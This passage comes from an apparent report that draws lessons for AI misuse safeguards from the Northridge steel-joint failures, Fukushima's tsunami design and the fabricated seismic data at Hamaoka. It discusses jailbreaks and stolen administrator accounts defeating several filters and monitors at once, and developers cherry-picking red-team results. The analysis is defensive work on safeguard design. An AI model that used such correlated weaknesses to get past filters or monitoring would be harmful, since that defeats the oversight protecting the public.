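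Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check. But if a company vetoes a review, the public has no way to know the review took place. For its November review of a different section, on automated research, METR had access to extensive non-public data and kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

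Anthropic's February 2026 report claimed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### The dispute over safety cases

Some specialists in industrial safety think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965, and their cases cover a system from its first design to its retirement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and declares it safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design,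 and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision that someone has already made. They also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for attaching evidence to a claim without an argument for why the evidence supports it.

AISI defends safety cases by arguing that they tie the evidence to a precise claim about what "safe" means. This precision is valuable because it helps critics see what each claim supports. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a critic who rejects the claim that the testers are better than the attackers can immediately see which conclusions depend on it. Their hypothetical developer also keeps testing while the model is in use, which partly answers the complaint about finished models.

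The example doesn't cover whether the developer could have made the model itself less dangerous, for instance by training it so that it never acquired the harmful knowledge. Parts of it could also be criticized as paper safety, because several important claims have "expert assessment" as their only evidence. These include the claims that the set of harmful requests is representative and that the numbers in the uplift model are conservative. A reviewer would need to know who the experts were, what they disagreed about and whether they knew which answer the developer wanted.

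Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Anthropic's amendment on insiders, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI incidents at METR, makes a related argument about the danger of humans losing control of AI. She finds companies' present claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish enough of it that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

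For misuse safeguards, the two approaches conflict less than this suggests, because the uplift model shows which evidence is missing. Developers would have to keep the details of the tests from the public, as with records of real attacks, but they could publish the number of testers, their experience, the hours each one spent and the share who succeeded. Those figures would be enough to draw the part of the fragility curve that the tests covered and to show how many hours short of the design level the testing stopped.

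## Case report: the Northridge earthquake of 1994

At 4:30 a.m. on 17 January 1994, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the northern suburbs of Los Angeles. It cracked joints in about 100 buildings with welded steel frames, a type that many engineers considered almost immune to earthquake damage. Researchers had tested such joints for decades, but mostly at smaller sizes than builders were using, and they had explained away many of the failures.

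### A moderate earthquake on an unmapped fault

The earthquake happened on a previously unmapped thrust fault, where one block of rock slides up over another. *The Magnitude 6.7 Northridge, California, Earthquake of 17 January 1994* (Jones, Aki and colleagues, 1994) reports that the rupture began about 19 km underground and stopped about 8 km below the surface. The earthquake killed 33 people directly, left more than 20,000 homeless and cost an estimated $13 billion to $20 billion.

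Luco reports in *Seismic Design and Hazard Maps* (2019) that an instrument at Tarzana, near the fault, recorded a peak horizontal acceleration of 1.8 g, then a world record. American design maps at the time still capped acceleration at 0.4 g. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the maps showed an "effective" acceleration that leaves out the briefest spikes. But Jones and colleagues concluded that the shaking exceeded the design code, especially at the high frequencies that affect short, stiff buildings.

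The peak accelerations were, on average, within one standard deviation of the mean for other earthquakes of that size, so this shaking was less exceptional than the record suggests. From the movement of the region's faults, Jones and colleagues estimated that an earthquake this large must strike somewhere around Los Angeles an average of about once every 40 years. That gives a 71% chance of at least one in 50 years.

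Many of the structures that failed had known weaknesses. Several older concrete buildings partly collapsed, as did apartment blocks with poorly braced parking areas on the ground floor. Seven freeway bridges collapsed, and the state had already scheduled five of them for strengthening. The steel frames surprised engineers most.

### Joints that cracked instead of bending

Engineers expect a very strong earthquake to damage a steel frame. The beams should bend permanently near the columns and absorb energy, much as a paper clip bends without snapping. Because of this property, called ductility, the code let engineers give steel frames only a fraction of the strength needed to avoid permanent bending in the design earthquake.

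In the usual joint, builders welded the top and bottom of the beam to the column and bolted the middle. Engineers expected this joint to rotate by 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree, without losing strength. *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes* (Reis and Bonowitz, 2000) reports that many joints cracked after very little permanent bending, and some before any. Some of the damaged buildings had experienced shaking weaker than the design level, so their engineers had allowed for a large enough load but had overestimated the strength of the joints.

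The confidence came partly from earlier earthquakes. *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* (Hamburger and Malley, 2019) reports that steel buildings seemed to do well in several moderate earthquakes, although engineers inspected them only briefly. By 1988, most engineers regarded the welded frame as "the gold standard". That year's Uniform Building Code, a model code used in the western states, required the usual joint in earthquake-resisting steel frames unless the engineer could show that another would work. Engineers who chose an alternative had to design it for forces 25% larger. This rule spread the same hidden flaw through thousands of joints. AI developers would take a similar risk if they all relied on the same type of filter.

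### What the earlier tests had found

Reis and Bonowitz reviewed about thirty years of laboratory tests on more than a hundred joints. In nearly every test programme, some joints had broken suddenly, with little bending beforehand. Researchers often blamed poor welding of that specimen, and they drew encouraging conclusions in most of their papers.

In 1985, Egor Popov and colleagues published tests of eight half-size joints for a 47-storey building in San Francisco. Six failed in a brittle manner, and only three rotated by more than 0.02 radians, the minimum the researchers had called essential. They still concluded that the tests had verified the design. The building's beams were to be 36 inches (91 cm) deep. No test programme before 1994 used beams deeper than 24 inches, but many of the joints that cracked at Northridge had beams 30 or 36 inches deep and up to four times as heavy as any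 tested.

In 1993, a month before the earthquake, Engelhardt and Husain published a warning after only one of the eight joints they tested rotated by more than 0.015 radians. Popov, the leading researcher in the field, later regretted that he "wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were". According to SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance*, engineers said in interviews that they had been too optimistic about the tests and had tended to forget poor results.

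None of these sources discusses AI, but red-team tests could create the same false confidence. If two of eight testers defeat a safeguard, the developer may blame a bug that it has since fixed and count the other six attempts as a pass. It may also have tested an older model than the one it released. A safety case should list every successful attack, including any the developer considers unrepresentative, and explain how the tested system differs from the released one.

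Overestimating a safeguard's strength can do as much harm as underestimating the attackers. In the earlier misuse example with k = 1, the safeguard had a median strength of 8,240 hours, and attackers succeeded once a century on average. If its true median strength were 824 hours, they would succeed once a decade, even if the developer had predicted the attacks perfectly.

### Looking for the damage

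Workers returning to the unfinished Getty museum found cracks in its steel joints, which were still exposed. At Santa Clarita City Hall, a broken bolt fell on an engineer's head when he opened a ceiling. Many other damaged buildings looked sound because they still stood straight and their ceilings and fireproofing hid the cracks. Inspectors had to strip these coverings away to see the joints, which was expensive even if they found no cracks.

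The discoveries led some owners near San Francisco to check buildings that the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake had shaken. One was a six-storey building that had been almost complete when the earthquake struck. People noticed minor cracks in the finishes and some movement of the windows afterwards, but nobody examined the frame until 1996, so for seven years the building counted as part of the good record of steel frames. Engineers then looked at about 16 joints and found damage in 12. They eventually found 107 damaged joints, which cost $2.5 million to repair.

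Once inspections began, people also overcounted the damage. SAC Joint Venture's *Project Description* gives a figure of over 200 damaged buildings, but Reis and Bonowitz consider this unsupported and think about 100 is probably correct. About two-thirds of what inspectors first counted as damage was flaws in the welds, most of which are now thought to be older than the earthquake. Some writers also mistook lists of buildings awaiting inspection for lists of damaged ones. No steel frame collapsed, and of 155 buildings with adequate inspections, 65 had no damaged joints and only three had damage in more than half of the joints inspected.

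A stolen model or a successful jailbreak may also leave no visible sign, so a developer should decide in advance what will trigger a search. Reis and Bonowitz found that joints could be cracked even where there was no visible damage, and that stronger shaking made cracks more likely. By analogy, a developer should search after signs of an attack, such as a break-in at another company or a newly published jailbreak, without waiting for evidence of harm. Investigators should record weaknesses separately from evidence that someone exploited them, or they will overcount, as the inspectors did.

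The developer also needs to keep its records. Engineers could find the 1989 cracks in 1996 because a crack stays in the steel until someone repairs it, but a developer that deletes its logs after a month may never find out what an attacker did.

### The SAC programme and the new joint rules

Three organisations formed the SAC Joint Venture in mid-1994 to investigate the fractures: the Structural Engineers Association of California, the Applied Technology Council and a group of Californian universities. The federal government provided most of the money for the $12 million programme. Researchers surveyed damaged buildings, modelled their behaviour and tested more than 120 full-size joints. They found that several causes had combined:

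- The stress was greatest where the beam met the column, which was also the weakest part of the assembly.
- To make the lower weld, the welder often sat on top of the beam and had to stop and restart at its middle, which left defects.
- Builders left a steel backing bar behind the weld, where it hid defects from view. Ultrasonic tests could not find them reliably.
- Builders had adopted a faster welding process in the 1960s. The most common welding wire had no specified toughness, or resistance to the spread of cracks.
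- Over time, builders used fewer and larger beams, which put more strain on each joint. The steel in the beams was also often stronger than specified, so the weld could be weaker than the beam.

The first new rules came before most of this research. In March 1994, the city of Los Angeles required builders to remove backing bars and reinforce the welds. But builders kept using the old joint in new buildings through the spring, because officials lacked the authority and the data to stop them. The county suspended use of the joint in July, and the city did so in August. On 14 September, an emergency change removed the joint from the Uniform Building Code and required engineers to show by testing that a joint could withstand repeated back-and-forth loading.

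Reis and Bonowitz object that the eventual requirement for two or three matching tests again ignored reliability. A joint with a 30% chance of failing each test would still pass three in a row about 34% of the time. The new rules did discourage engineers from extrapolating, because those who relied on existing tests had to use the sizes tested.

Another new rule, which favoured frames with more joints, had weaker evidence behind it. Some of the first damage was found in a building with few joints to share the load, and this helped persuade code writers to make the change. For a typical low-rise office, the 1997 code in effect required 12 to 16 earthquake-resisting joints in each direction on every floor. Later analysis found no useful correlation between the number of joints and the damage. Sharing the load among more joints may still be sensible, but the Northridge data don't establish that.

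### From emergency rule to adopted code

The 1997 Uniform Building Code also introduced near-source factors, which increased design forces close to active faults by up to a factor of two. *Active Fault Near-Source Zones Within and Bordering the State of California* explains that these factors depended on the distance to a known fault, how fast the fault slips and the largest earthquake it can produce. Before 1994, such a rule could not have accounted for the Northridge fault, because nobody knew the fault existed.

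The 1996 national hazard maps partly filled this gap. Mapmakers added about 500 known faults and spread some of the hazard around the locations of past earthquakes to allow for undiscovered faults. An AI developer that lists only known groups in its design-basis threat could add an allowance for unknown ones.

Lessons from Northridge entered the codes at very different speeds. The table combines dates from Luco, Hamburger and Malley and Reis and Bonowitz. It leaves out the 1997 change in the return period, which was made mostly for other reasons.

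| Lesson | First response | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Welded steel joints can fracture | City welding rules, March 1994; emergency code change, September 1994; SAC interim guidelines, August 1995 | National steel provisions, 1997; final SAC guidelines, 2000 |
| Shaking can be very strong near a fault | Near-source factors in the Uniform Building Code, 1997 | National design maps, 1997; International Building Code, 2000 |
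| Deep basins of sediment amplify slow shaking | Data from the 1994 earthquake | National hazard maps, 2018 |
| Shaking is stronger in the direction the rupture travels | Proposal for the 2002 hazard maps | Still not explicitly in the maps in 2019 |

American building codes normally change on a regular cycle. The US Geological Survey updated its hazard maps in 2002, 2008, 2014 and 2018. About once a decade, it also works with code writers to reconsider how to convert the maps into design values. The results go first into national provisions, then into a design standard and a model code.

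Some engineers complain that design values change too often. Suppose a city's value goes from 0.50 g to 0.55 g, then to 0.51 g, over three editions (invented figures). Owners may worry that a new building is already substandard, even though the changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the hazard curve. Code writers could reasonably ignore such small changes, but they would have been wrong to keep requiring the welded joint until the next edition. After Northridge, California passed a law that lets its building standards commission adopt emergency rules outside the regular cycle. AI policies could likewise combine scheduled reviews with a quick way to withdraw a safeguard that has failed.

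### Buildings that were already standing

The new rules for steel joints did nothing for buildings that already had the old joints. In mid-1994, Los Angeles officials drafted an ordinance that would have made owners inspect and repair every welded steel frame in the city, about 1,000 buildings. To make it politically viable, they limited it to areas where inspectors had already found serious damage, which left about 300 buildings, and then dropped residential buildings. The ordinance that the city council passed in February 1995 excluded the downtown high-rises. Reis and Bonowitz point out that inspectors may have found no damage there because they had hardly looked.

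Los Angeles already had evidence that strengthening old buildings could work. A city programme had strengthened 6,000 brick buildings since the early 1980s, and nobody died in a building of this type in the Northridge earthquake, although few stood near the epicentre. But the city did not require owners to strengthen the weak apartment blocks and older concrete buildings until 2015, 21 years after the earthquake. LADBS's *Mandatory Soft-Story Retrofit Program* (2016), a notice from the city's building department, explains that the ordinance covers wood-framed buildings from before 1978 with weak ground storeys, and older concrete buildings that cannot bend safely.

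The city estimated that it had about 13,500 of the wood-framed buildings and 1,400 of the concrete ones, according to a legal summary co-written by Vicky Chau. Owners of the wood-framed buildings have seven years to finish the work after they receive a notice, according to the consultancy Partner ESI. A 2024 City of Los Angeles report lists eight concrete buildings that the city owned and still had to strengthen or demolish.

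The city's retrofit records also contained errors. After the Los Angeles Times published a map based on them, several owners complained that it wrongly showed their buildings as not strengthened. The newspaper's investigation, *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024), found that the errors went back years. *Los Angeles Non-Ductile Concrete Ordinance Requirements*, a guide from the engineering firm SGH, does not include steel frames in its list of building types under mandatory retrofit.

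A revised AI policy has the same limitation if it applies only to new models, because older ones stay in service with weaker safeguards. For models on its own servers, a developer can fix this much faster than a city can strengthen buildings. It can add a filter to every model within days, or retire any it can't protect. It needs an accurate list of the models and versions still in use, including any that customers run on their own machines.

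Nobody can do this for published or stolen model weights. Los Angeles could notify building owners because the buildings stayed in place and the city could identify their owners, but a developer cannot trace every copy of its weights. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore rely mainly on an inability case. That case has to hold for as long as people use the weights, even as they find better ways to train and prompt the model.

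## Case reports: Tohoku in 2011 and the fabricated data at Hamaoka

The steel joints at Northridge were weaker than engineers had believed. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the bigger mistake was underestimating the load. The owner had prepared for a tsunami about 6 m high, but the water rose to about 15 m. At Hamaoka, another Japanese plant, staff tampered with the calculation that set the design level, and the regulator accepted the result.

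### Why the official models left out a magnitude 9

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake broke the boundary between two tectonic plates off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing.

The government's earthquake committee had divided this boundary into segments. It gave the segment off Miyagi a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years, and allowed for about magnitude 8 if a neighbouring segment broke too. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.

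The committee relied mainly on about 400 years of written records, which contained no magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku. The seafloor there is also old, and the theory that had misled seismologists about Sumatra implied that giant earthquakes occur only where the seafloor is young.

Plate motion should have raised more doubt. The Pacific Plate moves towards Japan by about 8 cm a year, and the known earthquakes accounted for only part of this. Many seismologists assumed the plates slid past each other quietly between earthquakes. Instruments on land were too far from the trench to show whether the shallowest part of the fault was stuck. In 2011 that part slipped by about 50 m, or more than 600 years of plate movement, so 400 years of history was too short to show the pattern.

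A court chronicle describes a tsunami in 869 that flooded the plain around present-day Sendai and drowned about 1,000 people. From about 1990, geologists found sand that the tsunami had left several kilometres inland, with two older layers beneath it. In 2001 a group of them estimated that such tsunamis occurred every 800 to 1,100 years, and pointed out that more than 1,100 years had passed since the last one.

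In 2008, however, modellers found that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.4 could explain the sand. Such an earthquake would have released only about an eighth of the energy of the magnitude 9 earthquake in 2011. The estimate was probably too low, because a model fitted to the edge of the sand gives a minimum. On part of the Sendai plain in 2011, the visible sand stopped about 3 km inland, while the water went more than 4 km. The committee was finishing a revised assessment that included the 869 tsunami when the 2011 earthquake struck.

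### The design height at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s. When the government licensed the first reactor in 1966, the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi writes, nobody imagined that a giant plate-boundary fault lay in front of it. Tadano (2025) quotes him in *On Ground Motions Set without Specifying a Source*, a court presentation against another Japanese nuclear plant.

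TEPCO based its first design height on a single event, the 1960 tsunami from Chile. It cut a coastal bluff of more than 30 m down to 10 m for the first four reactors and put the seawater pumps at 4 m.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height above the plant's reference sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Water level at a nearby port in the 1960 tsunami | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Computer models of earthquakes like those on record | 5.7 m |
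| 2008, internal | The 869 earthquake | about 9 m |
| 2008, internal | An earthquake like that of 1896, moved to the trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on the seabed | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Flooding around the first four reactors | up to about 15 m |

The 15.7 m estimate was based on a 2002 report by the government's earthquake committee. In 1896 an earthquake further north had caused a tsunami that killed about 22,000 people. The committee said a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and put the chance over 30 years at 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. TEPCO's own method left out the trench off Fukushima because there was no record of such an earthquake there.

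TEPCO managers saw the 15.7 m figure in 2008. They doubted the committee's reasoning and asked a society of civil engineers to study the matter, but built no new defences while they waited. They reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Other specialists shared the managers' doubts, and Japanese courts later acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence. But protecting against a hazard can be justified even if the theory predicting it is unlikely, provided the harm would be great enough. A 6% chance in 30 years is a yearly chance of about 1 in 500. Even if the managers had given the committee's view a weight of only 10%, such an earthquake would have had a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000. The highest wave would have been somewhat rarer, because not every such earthquake would send it toward the plant. For comparison, American designers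 of nuclear plants start from shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

It is less clear that a sea wall would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, partly because the 2011 tsunami was much larger than the one calculated in 2008 and came from a different direction. A wall built for the calculated tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one. One judge dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight buildings, and I find no flaw in the basic logic of that argument.

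 Watertight doors work whichever direction the water comes from, and TEPCO could have fitted them while the engineers studied the wave.

### Why the back-up systems failed together

The earthquake cut every outside power line to the plant. The running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Sensors at Unit 2 recorded 550 gal (1 gal is 1 cm/s², and 981 gal is 1 g), 26% above the design value of 438 gal. The safety equipment seems to have survived the shaking, although a parliamentary inquiry could not rule out some damage at Unit 1.

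The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. It wrecked the seawater pumps the plant needed to get rid of heat, then flooded the turbine buildings. Most of the generators stood in the basements, along with the switchboards that distributed their power and many of the batteries that ran the instruments. Some generators elsewhere on the site stayed dry but were useless because their switchboards had flooded. Only one of the plant's 13 generators, an air-cooled unit on higher ground near Unit 6, kept supplying power. Operators used it to save Units 5 and 6, but the fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3.

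This was a cliff-edge effect. The shaking exceeded its design value by a quarter but did little harm, because engineers build margins into structures. A generator in a basement has no such margin against water and stops working once the flood reaches the door.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why spare equipment did not help. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years, and each of the two generators in its basement has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. If a flood also cuts outside power and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the total rate rises to about 0.00101 a year, roughly a hundred times higher. Adding a third generator in the basement would barely change that rate, but moving one of the two uphill would cut it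 by about 98%.

A tsunami about 13 m high hit the Onagawa plant, which was further north and closer to the epicentre. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had first estimated a tsunami of about 3 m, but in the late 1960s its advisers chose to build at 14.8 m. People usually credit that decision to Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who cited the tsunami of 869. The company later raised its estimate to 9.1 m and then 13.6 m, both below the height of the site.

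Onagawa shut down safely, and hundreds of local people sheltered there, but its margin was small. The earthquake lowered the land by about 1 m, leaving the site about 0.8 m above the water. Seawater also entered a basement at Unit 2 through an opening for a tide gauge and disabled two of that reactor's three generators. One outside power line survived. The high ground helped most, but the plant was also somewhat lucky.

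### Two tsunami levels and new nuclear rules

After 2011 the Japanese government began planning coastal defences for two sizes of tsunami. Level 1 tsunamis come once every several decades to about 150 years, and sea walls should keep them out. Level 2 tsunamis, the largest class, come once every several hundred to 1,000 years. Towns accept that these will flood them, and concentrate on saving lives through evacuation routes, tall buildings and limits on where people live. Engineers also try to design walls that stay standing when water pours over them.

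Nuclear plants have stricter rules because their reactors cannot be evacuated. In July 2013 Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority brought in standards that require owners to reassess the largest earthquakes and tsunamis, protect the plant against them, and still prepare for damage to the fuel. The standards also cover existing plants, where the previous regulator had no clear legal power to require upgrades. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for building a back-up control centre that would work after a terrorist attack.

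European regulators ran stress tests in 17 countries. To find the cliff edges, they asked owners to increase the size of the earthquake or flood on paper until an essential function failed. Owners also had to assume that the plant had lost all power and cooling, however improbable that seemed, and work out how long operators would have before the fuel was damaged. This calculation does not require a hazard curve. The European Commission reported that at four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions, which is too little time.

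In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants in 2012 to obtain portable pumps and generators, which staff can connect when the fixed equipment fails. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can deliver more equipment within 24 hours. The Commission also asked owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods, and at many sites the new values exceeded those used in the original design.

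The commissioners' staff had drafted a permanent rule requiring owners to protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to keep the requirement for the equipment but remove the requirement to protect it to the newer level. The majority argued that the Commission could deal with the new hazards plant by plant, and that it needed a stronger justification to impose costs on every owner. The dissenters objected that plants would be ready only for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier.

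The dissenters had the better case for what the general rule should be, although the majority's approach could work at plants whose owners have already acted. The equipment is meant for floods larger than the plant was originally designed to withstand, so storing it where such a flood could reach it repeats the mistake of putting generators in the basement.

### How staff at Hamaoka chose their waves

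The Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, above the expected source of a future giant earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015 under the new rules. To restart them, it had to establish the strongest shaking the reactors must withstand. Chubu Electric's *On the Design Ground Motion at Hamaoka* (2024) gives a peak acceleration of 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 g, for Units 1 to 4.

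Part of the work was simulating earthquakes on particular faults. The program builds the motion of a large earthquake by adding up many small ones, and uses random numbers for details that nobody can know, such as exactly how the rupture spreads. Each set of random numbers produces a different wave. In January 2019 the company told the regulator that it made 20 waves for each case, averaged them, and used the one closest to the average.

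Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriate Conduct in Setting the Design Ground Motion at Hamaoka* (2026) describes what staff did instead. From 2012 at the latest, they made many sets of 20, for example 100 sets, and picked the set whose representative wave they preferred. From 2018 they also used a more direct method:

1. They checked the representative waves of all the sets and found none suitable.
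2. They put every wave, about 2,000 in the company's example, into a spreadsheet and kept those that fitted under a design curve they had already drawn up.
3. They plotted these waves and chose one.
4. They picked 19 other waves so that the chosen one would be the closest to the average of the 20.

In the second step, staff used the proposed design level to choose which results to keep, although those results were supposed to test that level. American guidelines for hazard studies suggest hiding the actual accelerations from evaluators to prevent a much milder version of this problem.

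An invented example shows how much freedom each method gives. Suppose the peak accelerations of the waves follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 gal and a spread of 0.2. The average of 20 randomly chosen waves will usually be within 9% of 1,000 gal. Someone who makes 100 such sets and keeps the one with the lowest average can expect that average to be about 890 gal. Someone who picks the weakest 20 of all 2,000 waves can get it down to about 590 gal. Staff had less freedom than this because real waves have to match in three directions and at many periods. They were also looking for waves that fitted the curve rather than the weakest ones.

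Nobody has published how much the manipulation lowered the design level. In March 2026 the company said it had not yet established what an honest calculation would have given. Its head of nuclear power thought the manipulation was probably meant to make the shaking look smaller, according to the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, suggests that staff wanted to avoid going far above 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. Kamisawa, who writes for a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, calls this a guess, but it fits the company's description of the second step.

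The regulator's scrutiny prompted the second method. In May 2018 its reviewers told the company to include an earthquake on a fault close to the plant, and to assume that nearby faults could rupture at a shallower depth than the 8 km it had proposed. The company moved the limit to 5 km. Both changes should make the calculated shaking stronger. The reviewers had secured changes to the inputs they could see, but staff could offset the effect when they chose the wave.

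### How the fabrication came out

From August 2018 onwards, people inside the company repeatedly pointed out that the documents for the regulator did not describe what staff were doing, but nobody corrected the documents. Chubu Electric had appointed an in-house expert that year to check the documents independently, but no rule required anyone to confirm that staff had dealt with the expert's comments. A small group chose the waves without writing down its reasons, and gave instructions to the contractor in meetings and emails.

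Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2023 the regulator judged the design shaking "generally appropriate". The regulator began to investigate only after an outside tip in February 2025. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) attributes the tip to a whistleblower.

Even then, Chubu Electric took months to admit the problem. After the first meeting with the regulator in May, staff told the company's president that they could explain the matter technically. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the regulator asked to see the contractor's original reports. Within four weeks, the department admitted to the company's compliance office that the reports showed many sets had been used and that it had no reasonable explanation. The company told the regulator in December and the public on 5 January 2026.

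In September a panel of outside lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The records were too incomplete to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports the panel's finding that staff felt pressured by senior managers over restart delays, and that managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. The panel did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation, but both resigned.

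Chubu Electric filed to withdraw its restart applications on 25 September (Japan Today, *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*). It intends to apply again after reforming itself. On 26 November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). The plan contains 36 measures, and an outside committee will check whether the company carries them out (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Chubu Electric Submits Business Improvement Plan*, 2026).

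The regulator has not yet announced a penalty. *Seismic Data Falsification at a Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"* (Zhang, 2026) cites Japanese media reports of 1 December, which rely on unnamed sources. According to the reports, the regulator's inspectors put the breach at the most serious of four levels, and a penalty should follow before the end of the year.

The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told parliament on 24 November that the regulator was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable. He said it would not run its own cross-checks. *Regulator Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reports an objection from Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament. Drawing on the panel's report, Tatsumi argued that Chubu Electric had feared a cross-check most, and that staff would not have attempted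 some of the manipulation if they had expected one.

Tatsumi has a partisan interest, but the company's own report supports the argument. Traceable records would have helped, since the contractor's reports exposed the fraud as soon as someone asked for them. But those reports left out the waves that staff had rejected, so a reader could not tell what an honest choice would have been. A regulator that ran the program with its own random numbers would have detected the fraud without relying on the company's files. Repeating every calculation would be expensive, but repeating a few chosen at random would probably deter most cheating.

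### Planning for attacks beyond the design level

None of these sources discusses AI, so what follows is inference. The Japanese coastal plan suggests that an AI developer should plan for two levels of attack. Safeguards should stop attacks up to the first level. For stronger attacks, up to the second level, the developer should assume that the safeguards fail and plan how to limit the harm. It could detect the misuse, close the accounts, withdraw the model and warn the authorities who would have to respond. In the invented misuse example, about 83% of successful attacks were beyond the design level, so a safety case that covers only attacks up to that level leaves out most of the danger.

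The second level helps much less with stolen weights, because a developer cannot recall them. It is most likely to help by interrupting the theft, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the developer's systems. A developer should therefore set the first level higher for theft than it would if it could recover from a failure.

A stress test could find the cliff edges without an estimate of how often attacks happen. The developer would assume that one safeguard has failed completely, then another, and ask how much dangerous help an attacker could get before anyone noticed. If an attacker could get all of it within an hour, that failure would be a cliff edge like the flooded basement.

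It should look especially for one event that disables several safeguards. If the developer trained the model's refusals, an input filter and an output filter on similar examples, one way of disguising a request might get past all three. An attacker with one stolen administrator account might switch off both the filters and the monitoring. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then be as misleading as it was for the two generators. Emergency controls, such as the power to shut down access, should not depend on the systems that the attacker has broken into.

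TEPCO's three-year wait for a study suggests another rule. When a developer's own staff estimate that attackers could be much stronger than the design-basis threat, the developer should have a fixed time to add protection or explain in writing why it won't. It can also order more research, but it should start with cheap measures that would help even if the estimate is wrong.

### Having someone else recompute the inputs

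A developer's safety test results also vary randomly, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a safeguard has only a 20% chance of passing a test (an invented figure). If the developer runs the test ten times, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and a report that includes only that pass will look normal. The omission need not be deliberate, because a team under pressure to release a model can find a reason to discount each failure, much as researchers did with the steel joints.

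An outside reviewer who reads only the final report cannot detect this, however expert. The reviewer needs a record of every test, including those the developer discarded, and should recompute some of the results from the original answers. Better still, the reviewer should choose some of the requests and random settings and run those tests independently. The same applies to the threat estimates. If a developer says that only 1 in 1,000 accounts shows signs of misuse, someone else should check a sample of the accounts.

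Hidden manipulation of this kind differs from an openly published policy change, such as Anthropic's amendment to ASL-3, which critics could read and dispute. Outsiders can argue about a stated threat level without special access, but they need it to check whether the numbers behind that level are real.

Independent checks will still miss some things, so employees also need a way to report problems to someone outside the company. At Hamaoka, colleagues spotted the problem in 2018, but the regulator didn't hear about it until 2025.

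## Where earthquakes and attackers differ: adaptation and changing hazard

An attacker can study an AI safeguard and adapt to it, whereas a building's design doesn't affect the fault beneath it. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can look for its weakest filter, wait for a better moment or switch to another company's model. This is the most serious objection to using earthquake methods for AI, because engineers draw a hazard curve on the assumption that a given level of shaking occurs at the same rate whatever they build. If stronger safeguards change who attacks and how, a developer can't draw the curve first and then read a design level from it.

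American security analysts argued about the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new Department of Homeland Security had to decide which of thousands of possible targets to protect, and the national laboratories proposed a method engineers had developed for reactor accidents.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

The simplest version of the method multiplies three numbers:

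risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. The earlier example of 20 groups a year trying to build a weapon used much the same formula.

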